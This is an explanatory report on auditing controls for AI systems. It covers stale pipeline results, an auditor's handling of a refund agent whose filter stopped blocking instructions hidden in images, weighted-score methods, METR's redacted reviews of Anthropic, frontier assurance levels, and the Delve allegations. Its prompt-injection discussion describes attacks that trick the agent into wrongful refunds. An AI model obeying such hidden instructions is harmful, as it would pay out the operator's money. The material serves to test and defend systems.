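|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, every time | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Declared inputs only | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Declared inputs and imported code | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| The above and installed software | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Everything, after any change that nobody declared | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

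Relying on declared inputs avoided 83.4% of the work, but 31% of the projects reused a stale result at least once. In steps that evaluate a model, 4.9% of reused results were stale, compared with 2.8% for training and 2.0% for preparing data. This is a problem for auditors because the evaluation results are the ones they want.

A stale result can still be correct. The researchers read through 40 cases and found a real undeclared input in 36. In 22 of those, the change was harmless, such as a new log message, and in the other 14 it had plausibly altered the output. Applying that rate of 14 in 40 to the 3.3% suggests plausibly altered output in roughly 1.2% of all commits.

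One of the 14 was in the public code that the assessor's office of Cook County, Illinois, uses to estimate home values for taxation. In January 2024, someone corrected a line in the script that checks whether the valuations are uniform and fair. The old line had made 1 the maximum for estimates instead of the minimum. Because the script wasn't a declared input, DVC would have kept the old fairness figures. The replay found stale results in 83 of the 264 commits before the office declared its scripts in August 2024, and in none of the 141 after.

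The remedy that worked there also takes little extra work elsewhere. A program can trace which code files each step imports and add them to the step's declared inputs, which cuts the share of commits with stale results from 3.3% to 0.4% and adds 1.8 percentage points of work. Spot checks were less effective. Rerunning a random 10% of the reused steps and declaring each missing input found removed at most 22% of the commits with stale results. An undeclared input has a 0.9ⁿ chance of escaping n such checks, so after ten releases in which it mattered, it would still have a 35% chance of being missed.

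The percentages may not carry over to companies, because many public projects are coursework and a commit is a much smaller event than a release. There is also little direct confirmation. The researchers tried to rerun 40 of the flagged cases, and only three produced a usable comparison, one of which showed a changed output. Most of the others wouldn't run from the published files, often because a file or software package was missing. These failures also cast some doubt on the declarations.

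### What measurable controls miss

Machine-readable records are faster to produce and check. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues complain that evidence is often six months old when an auditor asks for it, whereas their tool writes it while the model trains. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's gate checks nine controls in less than half a millisecond. Customers could also compare two suppliers line by line if both used the same formula and the same groups.

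But a company that wants automatic results will tend to choose controls that produce a number, and that number may not measure what matters. The two controls on the trained credit model require an accuracy of at least 0.70 and a gap between groups' approval rates below 0.10. A program that approved every applicant would pass both, because it would be right for 700 of the 1,000 loans and would treat all groups alike. Under Penn State's assumptions of a 35% profit on a good loan and a total loss on a bad one, a bank that used this program would lose 5.5% of the money it lent.

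A perfect model, one that approved exactly the borrowers who repaid, could do worse in the same audit. Its approval rates would be 60.0% for code 1 and 73.4% for code 3, a gap of 13.4 points. If the control compares all four codes, as the gender ratio apparently did, the model would fail. *Group Fairness Metrics* points out that a perfect classifier can't have equal approval rates when repayment rates differ between groups, and calls the metric only "very loosely inspired" by the law on discrimination. People who know the law and the borrowers should decide whether the bank should accept the gap.

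A person's judgment can go into the same file. One of the 16 properties allows a control to be evaluated manually, and the record then needs the person's reasons instead of a formula. When the shop's payments specialist reads ten refund cases to judge whether employees pay attention, the record should include the ten order numbers, the specialist's name and a paragraph explaining the opinion. A dashboard can't average that paragraph with the other results, so the auditor should list such opinions separately, with a link to the full text.

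## From test results to an overall conclusion

The shop's auditor now has evidence records showing that the hold on large refunds passed its test and the input filter failed. One failed control can matter more than a dozen that worked, so the auditor can't reach an overall conclusion by counting passes alone.

### After a failed test

The filter had to block at least 190 of 200 attacks but blocked only 150. The auditor starts by looking for the cause. Because the test covered every filter version used in the quarter, the auditor can split the results by date:

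| Filter version in use | All attacks blocked | Attacks hidden in images blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July to 19 August | 191 of 200 | 38 of 40 |
| 20 August to 30 September | 150 of 200 | 0 of 40 |

The change log shows that engineers updated the software that reads text in images on 20 August. Nobody ran the fixed test conversations first, because this software wasn't on the list of components that require them. So the control that requires testing before every change has failed too, and the auditor should check what else is missing from that list.

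The auditor next judges how severe the failure is, based on how likely it is to let harm through and how large that harm could be. Under the PCAOB's AS 2201, severity doesn't depend on whether an error has actually occurred, so a broken filter can count as a severe failure before any fraudster exploits it.

Before the update, the filter blocked about six attempts a week that came in images. If they kept arriving at that rate, about 36 got past it in the six weeks to 30 September. Each could cost the shop up to $100, or $3,600 in all. The auditor had already allowed $3,760 for ordinary failures of the hold and the filter, which brings the total to $7,360, well above the board's limit of $5,000.

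The auditor then looks for a compensating control, one that covers the same risk well enough to make up for the failure. The PCAOB requires it to be precise enough to prevent or detect an error of material size. The shop has four candidates:

- The $100 hold works, but the estimate already relies on it to cap each loss.
- The weekly review misses whatever the filter misses.
- Since mid-October, an employee has read every refund request that comes with an image. This can't make up for August and September.
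- The agent's model ignored 49 of the 50 attacks that got past the filter.

The model's resistance is the best candidate, but those 50 attacks are a weak test of it because 40 are variants of two patterns and the auditor tried them on only one version of the agent. The auditor writes 60 new image attacks, each built differently, to send to every version that customers used after 20 August. Before sending them, the auditor must set the threshold for failure. The shop can bear another $1,240 in losses, about a third of $3,600, so the control fails if more than a third of the attacks could succeed.

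Suppose four of the 60 attacks succeed against the weakest version. The true rate could then be about 15%, which would mean five or six wrongful refunds and a loss of about $540. The total of $4,300 is within the limit. But a customer who finds a working attack will probably repeat it, so the auditor should also search those six weeks for customers with several small refunds.

The failure's effect on a claim depends on the claim's wording. If the shop claims that its controls kept the expected loss below $5,000, the claim still holds, though the report should list the model's resistance to attacks among the controls that support it. If the shop claims that its filter blocked at least 95% of known attacks all quarter, the claim is false from 20 August, however well the model resisted them. The failure doesn't affect the claim that employees released large refunds before payment.

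### A weighted average: the Copilot case

Working through each failure like this takes time, and a company with hundreds of AI agents may want software to do it. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) proposes a method that breaks a claim into risks and ties each risk to tests. People set the weights and the required scores. Software then averages the test scores for each risk, and averages the risk scores to get a score for the claim. It can repeat this daily.

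Their worked case is an invented professional services firm with 2,000 staff. It is trying out the assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, along with an agent of its own that draws on company documents. The firm's board claims that the two "maintain data protection and adversarial resistance throughout their lifecycle". Seven tests cover two risks:

| Risk | What the test checks | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
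| Data leakage | Files have a sensitivity label | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Data leakage | A policy stops Copilot from summarising files labelled sensitive | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Data leakage | The log captures every interaction | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Data leakage | Controls on unapproved AI apps are active | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Prompt injection | The agent resists automated attacks before release | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Prompt injection | Protection against abusive prompts is active | 0.80 | 0.30 |
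| Prompt injection | Users need a second login factor and an approved device | 0.90 | 0.20 |

The weighted scores are 0.85 for data leakage and 0.77 for prompt injection (the use of hidden or manipulative instructions). Each risk needs 0.80 to pass, so data leakage passes and prompt injection fails. The claim's score is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.77 = 0.818, which is above the 80% the board requires. The resulting rating is "Green with Exceptions", although three of ten injection attempts succeeded.

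That result depends on very little evidence. If one more of the ten attempts had succeeded, the total would have been 79.8% and the claim would have failed, while one fewer success would have meant that both risks passed. At 95% confidence, three successes in ten are compatible with a true attack success rate from about 7% to 65%, and at the upper end the total would be about 75%. The calculation doesn't account for the number of attempts, so a score from ten attacks counts as much as one from 10,000.

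The total also depends on the weights. It would fall below 80% if data leakage had a weight of less than about 0.37, and the paper doesn't explain why the firm chose 0.6. With a weight of 0.6 and perfect scores for data leakage, eight of the ten injection attempts could succeed and the claim would still reach 80.8%.

The scores are also of different kinds. One is a share of files and another a share of attacks. The protection against abusive prompts is a setting that should be on or off, and it isn't clear what a score of 0.80 means for it. The logging test is supposed to confirm that the log captures 100% of events, so its score of 0.95 should count as a failure, but it raises the average.

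Averaging can also give the wrong result when controls depend on each other. The policy against summaries works only on labelled files. If 78% of sensitive files have a label and the policy blocks 85% of those, it protects 0.78 × 0.85, or 66%, of all sensitive files, while averaging the two scores gives 82%.

Lupo and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted score can mask local failures, but reply that their method checks every risk separately before averaging, records each failure as an exception and keeps the exceptions visible in the final result. In the Copilot case, the failed risk triggers a mandatory repair. This answer is reasonable for a manager who reads the exceptions. It is less convincing for the larger uses they have in mind, in which a company combines the results of many systems and shares them with regulators. At each step, someone is likely to pass on the colour rating without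 the exceptions.

The average also doesn't make the board's claim true. The board claimed both data protection and adversarial resistance, and good results for one don't establish the other. If the argument for the average is that strong data controls limit what a manipulated agent can reveal, then those are compensating controls. The auditor should test them as such by repeating the three successful injections and checking whether the agent reveals a sensitive file.

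The method's details are also unsettled. In one passage, each risk contributes a pass (1) or fail (0) to the next level instead of its score, which would give the Copilot claim 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0, or 60%. In another example, a claim needs 90% to be green, so 81.8% would be amber.

### Other rules for combining results

The simplest alternative is a minimum rule, under which every risk must pass. The Copilot claim then fails because 0.77 is below 0.80, and no choice of weights can change that. Lupo and colleagues themselves use such a rule to rate 13 existing audit frameworks, so that strength in governance can't hide weak auditing. Similarly, US auditors of internal control over financial reporting must issue an adverse opinion if they find even one material weakness, the PCAOB's most severe category, regardless of how many other controls passed.

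A minimum rule produces more false alarms as the number of controls grows. If 20 sound controls each have a 5% chance of failing their test, the chance that at least one fails is 64%. The rule can also lead auditors to reject an important claim because of a trivial failure. Accountants avoid this by judging severity first and applying the strict rule only to failures that could cause material harm.

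Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, use explicit rules instead. They start from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. Each control has an identifier, and an assessor scores it from 0 to 3 by inspecting a particular file, log or report. Each attack technique has its own rules for converting the relevant controls' scores into a feasibility level, also from 0 to 3. The scores aren't probabilities. A reader can trace every level back to the evidence.

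For the shop, one rule might be that a refund through a doctored image is highly feasible if the filter and the model's resistance both score below 2. The order lookup wouldn't appear in this rule, so a perfect score for it couldn't improve the result.

Huang and colleagues tried their rules on five open-source projects. They raised a selected group of controls to the top score and recalculated. For KServe, software for running AI models, the overall risk index fell from 198 to 184, and the number of techniques at the lowest feasibility rose from two to nine. The worst-case risk stayed the same because the core controls against some techniques were still missing. An auditor who looked only at the overall index would not have seen this.

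They also proved mathematically that strengthening a control can never make an attack more feasible under their rules. But people still decide which controls count against which attack, and the proof doesn't cover whether those decisions are right. Much of the evidence, such as configuration files, shows only that a control exists.

The auditor can also write out the argument from evidence to claim. Engineers call such a document a safety case, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for audits of leading AI developers, describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. For the shop's claim about losses, part of it could run like this:

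1. Until 19 August, the filter blocked 38 of 40 image attacks.
2. From 20 August, it blocked none, and the model's resistance was the main barrier.
3. In a new test, at most four of 60 image attacks got a refund from any version in use.
4. The hold capped each refund at $100.
5. At six attempts a week, the extra loss was therefore probably below $540.
6. This is wrong if attackers tried much more often once the filter had failed.

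This argument combines a sample, an attack test and a setting without treating them as the same kind of number. A critic can check the last step, for example by counting September's refund requests that included images. However, a skilful writer can make weak evidence sound convincing in such an argument, and two auditors may judge the same argument differently.

The written argument, combined with a minimum that each serious risk has to meet, is the best of these methods for a signed conclusion. The average is more useful to a manager who wants to track results from week to week.

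### The forms of conclusion

Auditors express the outcome in one of four standard forms. The choice depends on whether a problem is material, meaning large enough to affect a reader's decisions, and whether it is pervasive, meaning that it affects the claim as a whole. Take the claim that the filter worked as described from July to September:

| Form | When auditors use it | What could lead to it at the shop |
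|---|---|---|
| Clean | Enough evidence and no material problem | Every filter version passed |
| Qualified | A material problem confined to one part | The filter worked, except on images from 20 August |
| Adverse | Enough evidence of a material and pervasive problem | The filter let most attacks through all quarter |
| None possible, or a disclaimer | Too little evidence, and the gap could affect the whole claim | The shop lost all the filter's logs and old versions |

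Missing evidence can also lead to a qualified conclusion. Suppose one of the four filter servers lost its log for August. If the servers share the work equally, the lost log covered about 8% of the quarter's messages. The auditor could conclude on the other 92% and state what is missing.

Auditors treat scope limits differently depending on when they arise. The shop's auditor agreed at the start to leave out the model vendor, so the report only has to describe that boundary clearly. If the shop refuses access to the filter's logs halfway through the audit, the auditor has to consider a qualified conclusion, a disclaimer or leaving the engagement. The shop also can't avoid a bad result by asking for a weaker audit, because under ISAE 3000 a lack of evidence for reasonable assurance isn't a valid reason to switch to limited assurance.

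*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without good reason, and cites the international standard ISA 705 and its US counterpart AS 3105. But under those standards, missing evidence leads only to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer of opinion, because an adverse opinion requires evidence that something is wrong. An auditor who suspects concealment should report the refusal prominently so that readers can draw the inference themselves.

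Reviews of frontier developers don't follow these forms, but some come close. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had a small sample and coarse questions. METR was judging the report's argument, so the risk itself could still have been low.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A single overall verdict would have hidden one of these conclusions.

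### What METR saw and what readers can check

METR published the review together with a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The study measures how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, so it isn't an audit of controls. But it shows what happens to a conclusion when readers can't see most of the evidence for it.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news report, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if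 the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Its report therefore includes a list of what it could and couldn't discuss. Roughly, the evidence divides like this:

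| Question | What METR had | What readers have |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are benchmark scores rising? | Internal data, including scores for unreleased models | An estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| How much have training methods improved? | Estimates of algorithmic progress | No details |
| What could slow progress down? | Details of bottlenecks and forecasts | METR's general conclusions |
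| How does Anthropic divide computing power between capabilities and safety? | No finding, because Anthropic dropped the check midway | No finding |

The last row is a scope limitation because METR couldn't complete the check and so reached no conclusion. The redactions are a different problem because METR could use the redacted evidence to form a view, but readers can't check whether the view follows from it.

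Readers can't easily fill the gap from the public figures. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmark scores give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Because another expert might have read the same data differently, readers lose more by taking METR's word for it than they would if the evidence were clear.

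Readers must therefore judge METR instead of its evidence. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of the company's models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also discloses that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. These are good signs, but they only make it more likely that METR was honest and careful.

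According to METR, Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep competitors from using confidential details to speed up their own work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, so the company's wider policy is to show it to evaluators and have them publish reasoned conclusions. Withholding details has some justification, since publishing research methods could speed up the progress that worries people. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a particular redaction served.

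In September, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had argued that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the study and suggested that Congress should demand the full report. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

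Deep access can still help readers who never see the evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Readers with only the public version could not have known how close Anthropic's estimate was to 2.

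An unredacted review can still be limited by what the reviewers were shown. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. Anthropic could veto publication but redacted nothing. However, the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they could judge its reasoning but not whether its facts were right. METR had more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which four developers gave access to their most capable internal models. METR could also state that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

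A report should therefore answer two questions separately: what the assessor could examine, and how much of that readers can examine too.

### Four assurance levels for frontier audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how far readers can rely on a conclusion about a frontier developer. A higher level means more confidence in the conclusion, even when it is that the company's safeguards are poor.

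| Level | Time | Evidence it demands | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several model versions, with safety filters on and off; company statements; interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of training and test logs; records of computing power, incidents and decisions; interviews across departments; repeats of some company evaluations | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
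| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout; hardware checks; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

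The biggest change comes between AAL-1 and AAL-2. At AAL-1, auditors largely accept the company's statements as true. They might conclude, for example, that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, and could confirm that the company followed its own release rules for a particular model. Only the two highest levels are meant to deal with a company that sets out to deceive.

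The levels also address what the paper calls abstraction errors, in which an audit's findings are correct for the part it examined but don't hold for the company as a whole. An auditor may test the public product while staff use a riskier internal model, or test a configuration that engineers change a week later. Components that are safe alone may be dangerous together. A company may also protect its public service well but leave the model's weights easy to steal. The shop could make the first mistake by having only its customer agent audited while a second agent, for wholesale orders, has no $100 limit.

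The paper gives very uncertain cost estimates of $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 it called AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, though both might become possible in 2027 with heavy investment.

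Even the highest level includes no evidence of whether a developer's staff understand the work they approve. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that no published scheme tests this. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, AI writes at least 75% of new code. The paper proposes that auditors pick a piece of work and have the people responsible explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could.

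METR's November assessment doesn't fully match any one level. Its length, interviews and internal data resemble AAL-2, but it covered one question, not the company's safety practices as a whole. The check that Anthropic dropped would have used records of computing power, which AAL-2 requires. AAL-3 would have eased the problem of the redactions, because an oversight body would receive the unredacted report and could inspect the audit.

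## Checking another auditor's file

The shop's auditor signs the report in November 2026. Around the same time, the shop decides to sell its refund agent to other retailers and sends the report to an interested furniture chain. The chain's head of risk, who took no part in the audit, has to decide how much of the report to believe.

How much of the evidence readers can see depends on who they are. A buyer gets the report and has to ask for the evidence supporting it, though a supplier that wants the sale will often show more over a shared screen. A board member can send internal audit to get the evidence, and a regulator may have the power to demand the auditor's working papers. The same seven checks work for all of them.

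### Does the report cover what is on offer?

The evidence record for the hold on large refunds lists versions 41 to 47 of the agent. If the shop is now selling version 49, the head of risk needs a list of what changed after version 47, and new attack tests if the model or the prompt changed.

The bigger problem hidden by the scope in this case is that the $100 hold runs in the shop's payment system, which the chain isn't buying. The chain won't have the control that passed its test unless it builds a hold into its own payment system. SOC 2 reports list such dependencies under "complementary user entity controls", which are things customers must do themselves for the supplier's controls to work. This list is one of the most useful pages in the report for a buyer, though it is easy to skip.

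A SOC 2 report may also carve out companies the supplier relies on, such as the model vendor. The auditor then hasn't tested those companies' controls, so the buyer needs separate evidence about them.

### Follow a risk forwards and a piece of evidence back

For the second check, before opening the auditor's list of risks, the head of risk writes down the risk that worries them most, such as a customer getting a refund by hiding an instruction in a photo. The matrix links this risk to the input filter, and the filter's record leads to the 60 new image attacks the auditor tried after the filter had failed. The head of risk asks to see the four attacks that led to a refund, with the images and the agent's refund requests. If the shop offers a summary slide instead, the head of risk has not reached the evidence.

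For a different risk, such as the trick with three small refunds, the trace might end much sooner, at a weekly review that misses politely worded lies because nothing in them triggers the filter.

The third check works in the opposite direction, tracing a piece of evidence back to a risk. It can reveal results that the auditor saw but left out of the report. It works best with evidence of a possible problem, such as the nine payments without a logged request. The report should explain those payments or list them as an exception. If it doesn't mention them, the head of risk should consider whether other results are missing too.

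A buyer who can't see the file can check whether the auditor's report mentions problems known from sources that neither the supplier nor the auditor controls, such as a press report of an outage in August or a complaint from another customer.

### Repeat one test

The easiest work to repeat is the arithmetic, such as the calculation of the 4.9% upper limit in the record for the hold. Even this can expose a faulty test, as the two conflicting gender ratios did in the credit-scoring run.

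The head of risk can then repeat part of the test by picking five of the auditor's 60 refunds and asking the shop, without warning, to open the release record and the bank entry for each.

Retesting five of the auditor's 60 cases is a poor way to find a rare mistake. If the auditor got one case wrong, five random picks will include it only 8% of the time. If the auditor got 12 wrong, the chance of catching at least one is 69%, and ten picks would raise it to 91%. A small retest is mainly useful for checking whether the testing happened, because if nobody did it, the first case or two will probably show that.

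### New York's second look at 32 companies

A public audit in New York shows how much can change when someone repeats a review. The city's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An independent auditor must check the tool for bias every year, and the employer must post a summary of the results. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, then compares the groups using "impact ratios", like the gender ratio in the credit-scoring run. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

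In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a report on the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the state auditors interviewed staff at three city agencies, read the department's policies, and phoned in test complaints. They also rechecked 32 companies whose published bias audits the department had already reviewed.

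The department had found one problem among the 32. The state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Some concerned the quality of the bias audits or their data and methods, and others concerned the bias auditors' independence or the public posting.

Both teams looked at the same companies, so the gap between their findings probably comes from their methods. The department could have used its formal workbook for such reviews and consulted the city's technology office, but DLA Piper reports that it did neither when it judged potential violations.

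The 17 potential violations among the 32 companies don't show that about half of employers break the law, because one company can have several problems. The 32 also came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that had identified companies with posted audits, so an employer that ignored the law altogether would not have been among them. The department declined to investigate all 17 fully, though it may look at some, so they remain only potential violations.

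The department told the state auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That isn't very reassuring, because the department relies mainly on complaints, and 75% of the test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a company blog post, reports that there were 12 test calls and, over two years, two real complaints. With only 12 calls, the true share of lost calls could be anywhere from about 47% to 91%, but even 47% would be bad for a system that depends on complaints.

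The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate, which would extend its reviews beyond the summaries that employers post.

### Untested items, dates and money

The fifth check is to count the controls that have no real test result. Most rows in a SOC 2 Type 2 report end with "no exceptions noted", but in some the auditor adds that nobody could test the control because nothing had triggered it. This can be accurate, since a company that has had no security breach has had no reason to use its breach procedure. The reader should still count the control as untested and ask whether the auditor could have tested it another way, for example by watching staff handle a simulated breach.

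The sixth check compares dates. The shop's dates are in the right order, since the auditor tested the hold after the period ended on 30 September and signed the report in November. A conclusion dated 25 September couldn't have covered the whole quarter. A reviewer would also have reason to question a signature dated 1 October, because the auditor would have had only one day to test the last refunds.

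Reports also go out of date. If the audited period ended months ago, the supplier may send a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed since. The supplier's own management writes this letter, and no auditor has tested its claims.

For the seventh check, the reader asks who designed the controls, who wrote the tests, and who chose and paid the auditor. The audited company nearly always pays, so that alone is no reason to reject a report. It is much worse if one firm supplied the controls, the tests and the conclusions, or if the auditor's fee depends on a clean result. In the US, only a licensed accounting firm may sign a SOC 2 report, and readers can look up its licence with the state's board of accountancy. They have no equivalent way to check auditors under the White House accord, which doesn't specify who qualifies.

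### The Delve allegations

Delve, a start-up founded by two MIT dropouts, sells software that helps companies get through SOC 2 and similar audits. Investors had valued it at $300 million. In March 2026, anonymous former customers accused it of producing audit records without the testing behind them. Writing as DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, they drew on their own experience and on a leaked spreadsheet with links to 494 SOC 2 files, most of them drafts. They allege that:

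- 493 of the 494 files share the same template text, with little more than the client's name, description and diagrams changed.
- All 259 Type 2 reports contain the same conclusion about security incidents: nobody could test the control because the client had reported none.
- Some drafts already contained the auditor's tests and conclusions when the client hadn't yet described its system.
- Delve gave clients ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place.

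Delve denies the accusations. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports the company's reply that it doesn't issue compliance reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Delve also argued that its templates are "starting points only" and that overlap is to be expected when clients adopt the same set of controls. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that in April the founders called the posts a smear campaign built on "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context". It also reports that Delve disappeared from the directory of Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed it.

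Delve did concede something. A summary of press coverage by UDLAP, a Mexican university, has the chief executive admitting that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. Delve removed some audit firms from its network and offered clients free re-audits. The allegations were still unproven on 21 May, when Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, discussed them. (Chio runs a company that sells software for checking suppliers.)

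The allegations deserve the same checks as an audit report. Chio's figure of 493 "nearly identical" reports comes from a text search in which DeepDelver found the same sentence about security software in 493 files. That sentence is in the section where a company describes its own system, so Delve's explanation that clients start from a template could account for the repetition.

The 259 identical test results are harder to explain. Auditors reuse wording, and many small companies go three months without a security incident, but the same reports also state that no client had lost a customer or made a significant change to key staff roles. If each company had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers for three months, the chance that all 259 did so would be less than two in a million. At 99% each, it would be about 7%.

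One possible defence is that these were drafts and the auditors corrected them later. DeepDelver compared one client's draft with its final report, found no difference except the auditor's digital signature, and claims the same is true of the others. The audit firms' working papers could settle this. An auditor who tested a client's backups should be able to show which backups they tested and on what day.

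Some of the alleged faults would have been visible to a careful reader of a single report. Others would have required a question to the supplier:

| Alleged fault | Check that could expose it | What the reader would do |
|---|---|---|
| A report claims to cover five categories of criteria but contains tests for security only | Scope | Compare the opening claim with the list of tests |
| A control on cyber insurance has a conclusion about incidents | Risk to evidence | Ask for the insurance policy |
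| A client adopted minutes of a board meeting that never happened | Evidence to risk | Ask a director what the board decided about the risks in the minutes |
| The auditor passed daily backups that the client didn't make | Repeat one test | Ask to see yesterday's backup |
| Four controls went untested in every Type 2 report | Untested items | Count them, and compare reports from several suppliers |
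| Drafts contained conclusions before the client supplied its details | Dates | Ask for the dated test records behind the conclusion |
| Delve wrote the controls, the tests and the conclusions | Who designed and paid | Ask the auditor who wrote the tests |
| A draft has one audit firm's cover and another's licence number | Who designed and paid | Look up the number |

The dates in a finished report might have looked normal even if someone had written the conclusion months earlier. The clients could have noticed more easily, because they received drafts with the results already filled in.

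Clients also knew the price. DeepDelver describes an offer that fell from $15,000 to $6,000 and came to include a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test, in which security specialists try to break into a company's systems. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the test, it would have paid for the specialists at only $30 an hour. The client says it received only an automated scan. A board member can ask for a supplier's invoices, which a buyer rarely sees.

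### Why two clean SOC 2 reports can cover different controls

An honest SOC 2 report can also leave a buyer uninformed about AI, because each company chooses its own controls to meet criteria such as testing and approving changes to its systems. The AICPA publishes "points of focus" as guidance for each criterion, but a company doesn't have to address every one.

The auditor judges whether a supplier's controls are suitable based partly on the commitments the supplier has made to its customers. If the supplier never promised that its agent would resist manipulation, the auditor has much less reason to insist on a control against manipulation.

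The furniture chain might compare two suppliers of refund agents, both with clean Type 2 reports for the same three months:

| Criterion, roughly | Supplier A's control | Supplier B's control |
|---|---|---|
| Test and approve changes | Covers code, prompts and model versions | Covers code |
| Restrict access to data | Staff logins; the agent sees only the logged-in customer's orders | Staff logins |
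| Watch for unusual activity | Alerts on network intrusions and on unusual refunds | Alerts on network intrusions |
| Manage risks from vendors | Tests each new version of the vendor's model | Reads the vendor's SOC 2 report once a year |

Both auditors could test every control in the table and find no deviations. If an engineer edits the prompt without testing it and the agent starts paying refunds it used to refuse, supplier A has broken one of its controls, and its auditor may find out. The same edit breaks no control at supplier B, so B's next report can also be clean.

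The two suppliers may also have chosen different SOC 2 categories. Every report covers security, but the other four are optional. Processing integrity, one of the four, covers whether a system handles transactions completely, accurately and with authorisation, so it matters a great deal for an agent that pays out money. A supplier can leave it out and still truthfully advertise a clean SOC 2 report.

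The AICPA's pairing of SOC 2 with AIUC-1 adds tests of the agent itself. With an ordinary SOC 2 report, the head of risk has to compare the suppliers' lists of controls with the chain's own risks. Supplier B has no control in the table against hidden instructions, but its agent isn't necessarily easier to fool, because B may run an excellent filter that it never listed. The head of risk can ask B about this, but no auditor has tested B's description. If the chain wants an auditor to test the filter, it can make the purchase conditional on B adding it to the controls in its next report.
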